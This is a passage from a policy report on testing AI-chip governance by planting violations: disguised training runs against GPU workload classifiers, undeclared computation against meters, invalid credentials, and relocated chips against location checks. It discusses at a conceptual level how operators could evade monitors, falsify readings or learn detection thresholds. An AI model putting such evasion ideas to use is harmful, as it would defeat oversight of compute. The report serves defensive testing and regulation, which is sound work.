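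The types of planted run that were hardest to detect came from an evader who had studied the classifier. Rahman and Tajdari call this a "disaster scenario for governance", comparable to a developer stealing the classifier from the regulator. The forum post *Whitebox evasion is the baseline for GPU workload* instead treats it as the normal case, because two states that distrust each other would both insist on inspecting any monitor they agreed to use. I think the post is right about treaties, where testers should assume that the operator knows how the monitor works. A cloud company monitoring its own customers has a better chance of keeping its classifier secret.

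### New evasions matter more than new models

Gargiulo and Kulp found a similar gap with an external probe. They made 930 five-second recordings of ordinary work on one H200, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. They made another 680 of training disguised in four ways. Their classifier sorted the ordinary recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy.

It caught at least 99% of training disguised in three of the four ways, even when it had no examples of that type. Training disguised in the fourth way was much harder to catch. The ranges in this table are 95% intervals across the 17 models.

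| What the fitting included | Hardest evasion detected | Detected with an added rule |
|---|---|---|
| Only undisguised work | 30–74% | 90–100% |
| Also the three other types of evasion | 48–88% | 98–100% |
| All four types, but not the language model used in the test | 86–100% | 100% |

An unfamiliar evasion caused more trouble than an unfamiliar language model did. A tester with a limited budget should therefore look for new types of evasion before repeating a known one on more models.

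The added rule checks directly for the brief fall in power during an update. It raised detection to at least 98%, even though the software was fitted without any examples of the hardest evasion. But Gargiulo and Kulp designed the rule to deal with that evasion after seeing how it weakened the classifier. The improvement is therefore good evidence that the rule fixed a known weakness, but much weaker evidence that it would catch the next evasion. Every recording of training also contained at least one complete update, while a five-second period observed by a regulator may not.

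Training a monitor on disguised violations can also make it worse at recognising permitted work. Kimpson fitted two versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier to their recordings, one with examples of disguised training and one without, and tested both on the electrical current from the 23.4-hour experiment. The version with the examples detected all three runs in which training and inference shared the chip, but it also flagged every window of prompt-reading as training. The version without them flagged only 2.4% of prompt-reading but completely missed the best-hidden run.

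The two experiments used different recording equipment, which may explain part of the result. Still, anyone who fixes a monitor after it misses a planted run should retest it on permitted work as well as on that evasion.

### When to retire an old test

A planted violation loses much of its value once the monitor's designers have used it to refit the monitor. In Rahman and Tajdari's experiment, refitting raised detection of a familiar evasion to 100% in every round, even when it had been as low as 6% before. If a regulator plants last year's training run again after the supplier has studied it, a pass shows that the monitor still recognises that run, but very little about how it would do against an operator with a new method of evasion.

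The regulator should still keep some old tests, because they can show whether something has broken and allow a fair comparison with earlier years. But it also needs a reserve of evasions that the supplier has never seen, and it should report the scores on old and reserve tests separately. When a reserve test exposes a fault, the supplier needs the recording to repair it. That test then joins the old ones, and the regulator must replace it in the reserve.

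For the reserve, the number of types of evasion matters more than the number of runs. In Rahman and Tajdari's study, detection fell below 90% for five of the 20 types. If the next type were drawn at random from the same population, the chance of detection below 90% would be about 25% (95% confidence interval 9% to 49%). A thousand more runs of the same 20 types would hardly narrow that interval. Even 25% may be too optimistic, because a real evader would look for a type that works.

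Somebody other than the supplier should hold the reserve. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a similar plan. Lucid would build and repair the equipment, while a government-funded institute would write a test plan that Lucid could not review. They would agree before testing on how to publish the results, including bad ones. The planned targets include falsified power readings.

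These are a company's intentions, but the division of labour is sensible because it would avoid the inflated scores that TSA got from its airport-based testers.

Falsified readings are a particular concern for Rahman and Tajdari's classifier because it relies on software that the operator may control. They assume that nobody tampers with the readings, so their detection rates apply only if the readings are genuine. Manifund's *Adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors* describes a follow-up project that uses physical sensors for this reason. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) instead looks for signals that would still be useful if the verifier trusted neither the chip nor the computer around it.

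Comparing a GPU's own readings with a separate power measurement can also help detect disguised work. Rahman and Tajdari put a plug-in power meter on one desktop computer and ran 49 kinds of work. Some disguises kept the computer's main processor unusually busy, which showed up on the wall meter but not in the GPU's readings. Testers can use a planted run to test this comparison only if they keep both records. They also need a separate test in which somebody falsifies the GPU's readings.

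### What a power meter can miss

Inspectors who aren't allowed near the chips may have to rely on a power meter. Kimpson and colleagues examined what such a meter could establish about the amount of computation performed in one study, and about whether any of it was training in another.

Because the energy needed for one operation varies with the type of work, Kimpson and colleagues put the worst case for covert compute at 116% of declared capacity. They also staged violations on an NVIDIA A100 to see how much work a cheater could hide in practice, comparing honest runs with cheating runs that used the same total energy. Every cheating run passed the energy check, and the most work hidden in any run was equal to 41% of capacity.

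If the measurements behind the calculation are right, the true limit for this chip therefore lies between the 41% lower bound from the staged runs and the calculated upper bound of 116%. A cleverer planted run could raise the lower bound, but inspectors need more information to reduce the upper bound, no matter how many attempts fail.

If they could rerun the declared work on their own chips and knew how fast the operator's chip had been running, the worst case would fall to about 34%. No method for checking that speed is ready for use. Further assumptions about what the operator might be hiding reduce the figure to 5.9%. The energy readings in the experiment came from the chip's own counter, so an external meter might do worse.

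Training should be easier to detect, because its power use has a rhythm that a meter can pick up. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson and colleagues simulated a data centre in which many chips alternate between computing and exchanging results about once a second. A meter that took at least two readings a second detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs in five-minute windows, with a 1% false alarm rate.

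Of the eight types of evasion tested, only one seriously weakened the monitor. The strongest form of that evasion hid the training in up to 73% of windows, but the monitor would still flag the other 27%. A day contains 288 five-minute windows, so a cheating facility might produce about 78 flagged windows and an honest one about three. Telling the two apart would be easy if each window were an independent test with the same chance of detecting training.

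Kimpson and colleagues simulated 200 day-long cheating runs and combined the evidence from successive windows, with a target of at most one false alarm per 1,000 honest runs. They caught 44% of the runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. For 25 of the 26 runs they missed, the evidence wasn't growing, so the same test would not have caught them however long it continued. The average had concealed that the monitor hardly ever flagged these runs.

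Testers who plant many short bursts of training and average the results could easily overlook a group of runs that the monitor never catches. They should vary the planted runs, make some last as long as the monitor would have to watch real training, and report how many it never caught.

Hiding a training run made it less efficient. In small-scale training, the strongest evasion needed 93% more computation to reach the same result. Gargiulo and Kulp's four evasions slowed training by between 28% and 69% in the models for which they report the slowdown. That may deter a company trying to save money. But as the forum post points out, people who want to cause a catastrophe may accept the extra expense and delay, so testers shouldn't dismiss an evasion merely because it is inefficient.

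An alarm from the simulated monitor would also need investigation, because some permitted work has a regular rhythm like that of training. A company running a model over a large batch of documents, for instance, may produce a similar pattern. A test programme should include such work so that it measures false alarms as well as how often the monitor detects planted training runs.

### From one chip to a data centre

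These experiments were small compared with the training that regulators worry about most. Kimpson's recordings of electrical current came from a single chip running a model with 168 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that training changes. Gargiulo and Kulp used models with up to 21 billion, also on one chip. Rahman and Tajdari trained models with up to 70 billion, but never on more than eight chips at once. The largest training runs use many connected machines, which may make training easier to recognise because the chips have to exchange so much data. Results from the simulated data centre support this, but nobody has confirmed it with a meter in a real data centre.

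The permitted work was also simpler than a real operator's. Kimpson's monitor had to recognise only one model's activity and an idle chip, whereas a cloud company might run hundreds of models for customers whose demand changes by the hour. The reference would have to include every declared workload, and the more there are, the more likely inspectors are to miss one. Kimpson didn't test evasions that adapted to the monitor. Rahman and Tajdari did, but they handled both the evasion and the detection, and used only standard AI software.

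Planted training runs are much easier to repeat than tests with imitation bombs, because they take little chip time. Even if each run lasted four minutes, as the longest of Kimpson's episodes did, the 59 runs needed to support a detection rate of 95% would take less than four hours on a chip. A regulator could therefore spread the runs over different chips, days and types of evasion, and repeat them after every software update. Longer runs would take more chip time, but the regulator would need fewer of them.

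The next useful experiment would be at a working data centre whose owner agrees to it. Testers could first plant undisguised training to confirm that the monitor is on, then plant runs that increasingly resemble permitted work until it stops flagging them. They could do this without telling the analysts who read the alarms when the tests will happen. The 2026 experiments ended once software had recorded each alarm, so we still don't know whether anyone would have opened an investigation.

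## Staging simulated evasion of attestation, metering and location checks

Planted training runs test only workload monitors. To test attestation, metering and location checks on AI chips, a regulator could present an invalid credential, run an undeclared computation or move a chip from its registered place. There seems to be no public example of a regulator doing this, though an agency could be doing it in secret. The programme proposed here is therefore extrapolated from practice in laboratories, banks and border agencies, and the numbers in its examples are invented unless a source is named.

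Two published plans come close to this kind of testing. Lucid Computing's testbed would let a public institute try to fool new verification equipment. *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, proposes a trial period for location verification. In its summary, it recommends letting companies choose their own methods at first, so that industry can test them before the Bureau of Industry and Security decides what to require. Both plans would mainly test whether a technology works. A regulator also needs to check, by surprise and year after year, that a system in service still works.

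American authorities have also hidden location trackers in some shipments of servers containing advanced AI chips, according to Crouse's *US Reportedly Hid Trackers in Shipments to Monitor AI Chips* (2025). They wanted to see whether real buyers diverted the servers to China, so this was surveillance of possible smugglers rather than a test of a detection system.

### Running a known amount of computation

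A meter is the easiest of the three mechanisms to test, because the tester can calculate the correct reading in advance. Multiplying two square matrices (tables of numbers) with n rows each takes about 2n³ arithmetic operations. For 8,192 rows, that is about 1.1 trillion operations, so a million such multiplications take about 1.1 × 10^18. A chip that sustains 400 trillion operations a second would finish them in about 46 minutes.

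To turn this into a planted violation, a test controller at the site leaves the job out of the operator's declaration. The meter should record the extra 1.1 × 10^18 operations, within a margin of error that the testers set beforehand, and the regulator's staff should notice that the meter's total exceeds the declared total. The meter is at fault if its reading is too low, and the comparison is at fault if the reading is right but nobody asks about the difference.

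The size of the error can also suggest its cause. Suppose the tester runs one job of 1 unit and another of 10 units. If the meter shows 0.9 and 9, it is missing a tenth of all work. A developer could then perform 1.11 × 10^25 operations before the reading reached the AI Act's threshold of 10^25. If the meter shows 0 and 9, it may be missing the first unit of every job, and an operator could do any amount of work uncounted by dividing it into small jobs. Testers should vary the jobs' length and number format, and spread some jobs over several chips to check that the chips' readings add up to the correct total.

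For now, such a test would have to happen in a laboratory, because no trustworthy meter exists yet. NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence service does collect figures on a GPU's utilization, memory traffic and power draw, according to Converge Digest. A tester could run a known job and check that these figures rise when they should. That would show that the data reach the regulator, but none of the figures is a count of operations.

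### Presenting an invalid credential

Attestation depends on a verifier rejecting chips it shouldn't trust. To test this, the regulator asks the manufacturer to issue certificates for a few test chips and then make some of them invalid. One chip might have a revoked certificate and another an expired one. A third could be missing from the register of authorised chips, and a fourth could be genuine but running unapproved software.

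In each case the service should return a fail and alert a named person, who should suspend any permission that depended on the chip's good standing. Testers should also send valid credentials during the same period, because otherwise a service that rejected everything would get a perfect score.

If the service accepts a revoked certificate, it may be using an old revocation list. The tester can measure the delay by revoking a certificate and presenting it every hour until the service rejects it. With a three-day delay, a chip reported stolen on Monday still passes on Wednesday. If the service rejects the certificate but nobody acts, the fault is later in the detection chain, in the unread logs that the Trusted Computing Group warned about.

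Some chips can't return an attestation result, including the Hopper GPUs that NVIDIA covers in Fleet Intelligence. A regulator that requires attestation could place a Hopper chip on its register and see whether anyone follows up on the missing result. If the system treats a missing result as a pass, an operator who wants to evade the check has a reason to prefer older chips.

These are easy tests, like checking antivirus software with a harmless test file. They show that the service rejects credentials it can recognise as bad, but not that it would detect a forgery made with a genuine key. Researchers have already broken attestation on current hardware, so a regulator also needs vulnerability research.

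### Moving a chip

To test the location check, testers move an authorised chip without updating its registered location and see whether anyone notices. They first have to work out how far to move it. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) relays a CSET estimate that timed replies can place a chip to within about 20 miles at best, so the system can't be expected to detect a move to the building next door.

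The system's settings may allow much longer moves. Suppose a chip is registered at a site next to a server, and the system accepts any reply that arrives within 5 milliseconds. Given the speed of signals in optical fibre, the chip could be up to 500 kilometres away and still pass. If testers move it 300 kilometres and the system doesn't flag the move, the staff are not at fault, but whoever chose the limit should know that a border may lie within that distance.

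A test of the staff should move the chip much farther than the limit, for example 2,000 kilometres, and end in a country where the chip is legal. The testers shouldn't send a working chip to a forbidden destination, because if they lost it, they would have committed the crime they meant to simulate. A hidden tracker, like those in the American shipments, would independently record where the chip had been.

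A cheaper version leaves the chip where it is and changes its registered location in the database. The chip's reply times then don't match that location, and the system should raise the same alarm as it would for a real move. This tests the timing measurement, the comparison and the analyst's response at almost no cost. It doesn't test what happens when somebody unplugs a chip, ships it and connects it to a different network, so a regulator still needs to move some chips.

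A smuggled chip may also stop replying permanently. Testers can imitate this by switching off an authorised chip and timing how long it takes for anyone to ask about it. One version of the Chip Security Act, in Representative Bill Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), would let the Commerce Department require a report when a security mechanism fails to confirm that a chip hasn't gone to a forbidden country, but it allows "reasonable time" to check or repair the mechanism first. Until a rule specifies how long that is, testers can't tell whether an inquiry on day 30 should count as a successful detection.

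Regulators can also use actual smuggling as a control. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 NVIDIA H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. When investigators seize diverted chips that were under location checks, the regulator can look up their serial numbers to see whether its system had already marked them as missing.

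False alarms matter more here than in the other tests because there are so many chips. If a system checked 100,000 GPUs daily and wrongly flagged one in 1,000, analysts would have 100 false alarms a day and might take weeks to reach a real case. The regulator should also move some chips with the correct paperwork and count how many of those moves set off an alarm.

### Following one case to an inspection

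CSET expects location checks to produce leads, which inspectors would then investigate on site. A test that ends at the alarm doesn't cover the investigation, so the controllers should let at least one case a year continue as far as is safe.

For example, the regulator could set up a small company that buys a server abroad, registers it at a warehouse and secretly moves it to another country, leaving a non-working copy in the warehouse. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* reports that companies can pass audits by showing inspectors replica servers while the real chips are elsewhere, so inspectors need testing as much as software does.

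| Day | What should happen | Likely fault if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The software reports that the chip is in the wrong place | The location check |
| 3 | An analyst opens a case | Too many alerts, or nobody responsible for them |
| 10 | The analyst asks the company for an explanation and doubts the false one it gives | Training, or a rule that any written reply closes the case |
| 30 | Inspectors visit the warehouse | No budget or no permission from the host country |
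| 30 | They find that the server there doesn't work | Inspectors count machines without switching them on |
| 31 | The controllers end the test before anyone imposes a penalty | The controllers themselves |

The visit may well be the slowest step. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the Bureau of Industry and Security's resources as extremely constrained. If cases wait six months for a visit, a more accurate location check would only lengthen the queue.

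At least one official in each country has to know about the test, as the explosive in the Dublin flat showed. The controllers should also record the date of each step, even when everything works, because smugglers can resell a server in much less than 30 days.

### Who can stage the tests

A regulator has four ways to get access to a chip for testing. Each covers something that the others miss.

| Method | What it can test | Main weakness |
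|---|---|---|
| Renting chips as an ordinary cloud customer | Workload monitors, meters and the cloud company's checks on its customers | The tester can't move the chips or change their credentials |
| Placing the regulator's own chips at a cooperating site | All three mechanisms, and the response to an alarm | The regulator knows that these chips are genuine |
| Choosing chips at random from the operator's fleet | The chips that the operator really uses | The operator has to cooperate and may prepare |
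| Building a copy of the system in a laboratory | Dangerous or destructive attacks, as often as necessary | No evidence about the staff or the installation at any real site |

Renting is the only method that can keep the test secret from the whole operating company, provided the account looks like a real customer's. If the operator has to report how much computing its customers do, the regulator can also check whether the report includes the computing done for the test.

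At a cooperating site, the operator's senior managers would act as test controllers, much as senior managers at a bank do under the EU rules. That is reasonable when the regulator is testing a cloud company's defences against dishonest customers, but not when the regulator suspects the company itself.

Random selection comes closest to answering the question a regulator cares about, but it requires legal authority and notice too short for an operator to swap a chip or restore its original settings. An operator could also object that a test interrupts service to paying customers, so the law would have to settle who bears the cost.

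A regulator could sensibly start in the laboratory, where mistakes do little harm, and then use its own chips to work out procedures. Most routine tests could use rented chips, and a smaller number could use chips drawn at random.

### Altered chips and leaked thresholds

A pass shows that the system detected a breach on the chip tested. A cheater may have altered other chips so that the same breach on them goes unnoticed. If the regulator brings its own unaltered chips, even a thousand passes would provide no evidence about altered ones.

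Testing randomly selected chips helps to some extent. Suppose an operator has 10,000 chips and has altered 100 of them. If the regulator tests 59 at random, the chance that at least one is altered is about 45% (1 − 0.99^59). Testing about 300 would raise it to 95%. But an altered chip might behave normally during the test, so the regulator has to look for alterations directly, by removing a few randomly chosen chips and examining them in a laboratory.

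Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, point out that location checks recognise a chip by a secret key stored on it, which someone with physical access could potentially extract. They propose recognising each chip by its physical characteristics instead. In small-scale tests, their method re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, but those tests can't show how well it would work after years of use in a hot data centre. If a regulator adopted the method, testers could install a different chip of the same model and check whether the system detected the swap.

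Frequent testing can also reveal the detection threshold to an operator that learns which breaches drew a reaction. Suppose a meter raises an alarm when undeclared work exceeds some secret share of the total, between 0 and 20%. Testers plant 59 undeclared jobs, with sizes spaced evenly over that range. If the operator later learns which ones set off the alarm, it can locate the threshold to within a third of a percentage point and keep its undeclared work just below it.

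The regulator can limit this by reporting only overall results to the operator and by responding to alarms after a random delay. It could also shift the threshold slightly from week to week, or run the most revealing tests on its own chips at another site. All of this is harder when the operator sees the alarms on its own dashboard, as it does with Fleet Intelligence. NVIDIA has also published the code that collects the data, which lets customers check that nobody is spying on them, so a regulator shouldn't expect to keep secret what the system measures, though it can still hide how it interprets the measurements.

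### Tests between rival states

An uninvited test on another country's chips would look like sabotage or spying, and suspicion is already high. In 2025 China's cyber regulator met with NVIDIA over claims that its chips could track their own location and be shut down remotely (Schneier, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*, 2025). The following year Beijing denounced the plan to put three chip measures in the US defence bill (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). Any treaty would therefore have to include each side's consent to planted violations, with a list of permitted methods and a yearly maximum.

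The two sides could agree that the inspected country plants the breach on its own chips when a neutral body asks it to. Foreign testers would then never enter its data centres, and the inspectors watching the monitors still wouldn't know that a test was under way. But the inspected country would learn which breaches the inspectors miss. One remedy is for the neutral body to withhold each test result from that country until the inspectors have fixed the fault.

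To stop a state from later calling a real breach a test, the neutral body could seal a notice before each test giving the chip, the hour and the amount of computation. It could also send both governments a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the notice that would no longer match if anyone changed a word. The notice needs some random text, or a government could guess likely wordings and see which one produces the code.

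If the host writes the notices, a dishonest host might file one for every week of the year and produce whichever it needed. The treaty should therefore limit the number of notices, require a test for each, and have the neutral body open all of them at the end of the year. A notice should cover only what it describes, so if it mentions one chip for an hour and the monitor finds 500 chips at work, the other 499 are a possible violation.

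When an alarm goes off, the inspectors ask the neutral body whether it matches a notice. That body needs someone on duty day and night, because governments may act on an alarm overnight. If there is no match, the cause could be a fault or a real breach. To find out which, the inspectors can run a declared test on the same monitor, using both permitted and forbidden work. If it responds correctly to both, a fault is less likely, though an intermittent one is still possible. They can also compare the alarm with readings from a second sensor that doesn't share the monitor's power supply or software.

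A cheater may prefer to fake an occasional monitor failure. A run of unexplained faults should therefore lead to an inspection, even if each looks innocent.

### A plan for one year

A regulator with a modest budget can run many cheap tests but only a few expensive ones. The right-hand column gives the rate the regulator could claim with 95% confidence if the system caught every simulated evasion.

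| Test | Number in a year | Detection rate supported |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared computation of known size | 59 | 95% |
| Invalid credential, 15 of each of four kinds | 60 | 95% overall, 82% for each kind |
| False entry in the location register | 29 | 90% |
| Physical relocation of a chip | 5 | 55% |
| Case followed to an inspection | 1 | 5% |

If each of the 59 computations lasted 46 minutes, together they would take 45 hours on one chip and cost about $135 at a rental price of $3 an hour. At $20,000 each for transport, customs, insurance and staff, five relocations would cost $100,000, and the 59 needed to support a 95% detection rate would cost $1.18 million. If the system misses one of the five, the supported rate falls from 55% to 34%.

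Five relocations are still worth doing. A location check that misses half of all moved chips has a 97% chance of missing at least one of the five, so the regulator would very probably discover a bad system, though five successes wouldn't prove that a system is good. The regulator could also combine results from several years, but twelve years of perfect scores would support a detection rate of 95% only if the chips, software and staff had stayed much the same, which won't happen in this industry.

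The table also shows why a regulator shouldn't announce a single detection rate for its whole programme. A combined 154 catches in 154 tests would support a rate of 98%, but nearly all of that evidence would come from tests run entirely on computers.

Some cheap tests can also cover the analysts' response. The controllers could let 29 of the 59 undeclared computations reach the analysts and intercept the rest once the software had raised an alarm. If the analysts opened a case for all 29, the result would support a rate of 90% for the sensor, alarm and human judgement together, without anybody shipping a server. Sending the analysts more than 29 might take too much time away from real cases.

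The test dates should be random, and the tests should use many different chips. The regulator also needs to reserve money for retests, even if a relocation missed in March uses up the autumn budget. Most of the expense would probably be staff, as it was at Houston's laboratory.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

The United States is close to making location checks or inventories compulsory for exported AI chips. On 3 December 2026, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill. His was the last approval they needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). One of the three is the Chip Security Act. Of the other two, the AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and address Chinese companies' remote use of chips elsewhere, and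 the MATCH Act would restrict sales of chipmaking machines. As Faisal summarises them, neither of these two deals with how to check that a monitor works.

The text Huizenga offered in June is the best guide to what the Chip Security Act would do, though the final version may differ. The Commerce Department would have a year to impose a security mechanism on exported data-centre chips. It could accept timed replies, inspections or "attestations", which here means a trustworthy company's statement that it can account for all its chips, not a signed message from the chip.

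Under the June text, the department would have to assess how easily somebody could tamper with the mechanisms and estimate what it would cost to defeat them on a large scale, first within two years of enactment and then every year for three years. The text does not require planted violations, so the department could do this by interviewing experts and reading papers. The first study could also arrive a year after the mechanisms became compulsory.

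Another clause, which would let the department verify a chip's ownership and location "in a manner the Secretary determines appropriate", might allow it to stage tests anyway. The clause probably covers buying a chip and moving it, but it is doubtful that it covers secretly testing somebody else's chip in another country. Congress could settle the matter by adding one sentence that authorises covert tests.

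Three other provisions affect how a test would work. The requirements would not apply to chips inside the United States, so the easiest places to rehearse would not be covered unless companies volunteered. The act could not be read as requiring a kill switch, so a planted violation should lead to an investigation, not an automatic shutdown. On-site audits need only be "periodic". Rehman objects that periodic audits need not be random, and that an operator who knows the date can move the evidence before the auditors arrive.

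CSET proposes that a single body be responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several resales, and that a certified third party run the servers. This would make testing easier by giving the regulator a single register in which to plant false entries and someone to hold responsible if they go undetected. A separate body should run the tests.

### Objections from industry and critics

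In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America reports that Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, later said NVIDIA's staff had privately told him that they could meet the requirements. He had nothing in writing, and the company did not respond to requests for comment. NVIDIA's decision in November to require Fleet Intelligence from some foreign customers makes the claim of infeasibility harder to defend. The requirements can still fairly be called untested if that means nobody has published how often the system detects a chip in the wrong place. A series of planted relocations would address that gap better than more testimony.

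The Center for Cybersecurity Policy raises a different concern, arguing that adding location verification would create new weaknesses in the chips and in whatever depends on them. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the act, replies that the software would confirm only a chip's approximate region and could not reveal what the chip was computing. That is a good answer to privacy fears but a weaker one to the security concern, because even software that only checks location can contain a flaw that lets an intruder in.

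One objection, published in Tech Policy Press, is that a chip's location means little without context. A GPU in Singapore might be serving an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) similarly distinguishes between verifying where a chip is, who has it and what they use it for. If a location check passes every test, the regulator has evidence only about where chips are. That is a reason to test the other checks as well, but location is still useful, because a chip missing from its registered place is worth investigating no matter who was using it.

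Some critics object to the law more than to the technology. Shao (2026) finds its language ambiguous and its enforcement weak. The June text treats a breach of its rules as a breach of the main export-control law, which may answer part of the complaint, but phrases such as "reasonable time" are still vague. The R Street Institute complains in *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) that putting the act into the defence bill has inhibited debate. A longer debate might have exposed gaps such as the lack of a testing requirement.

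The Foundation for American Innovation, which supports the act, concedes that location checks in software are easier to fool than tamper-proof ones built into the hardware. It argues that software checks would still deter large projects, because a smuggler would have to falsify the location of many thousands of chips. That depends on whether falsifying the location of the last thousand chips takes as much work as the first thousand. If most of the work lies in finding a method, and the method is easy to repeat, the number of chips would do little to deter smugglers. The cost estimate in the June text is meant to address this question, but the department would get a more reliable answer by having a red team try its best method on one chip and then on a hundred.
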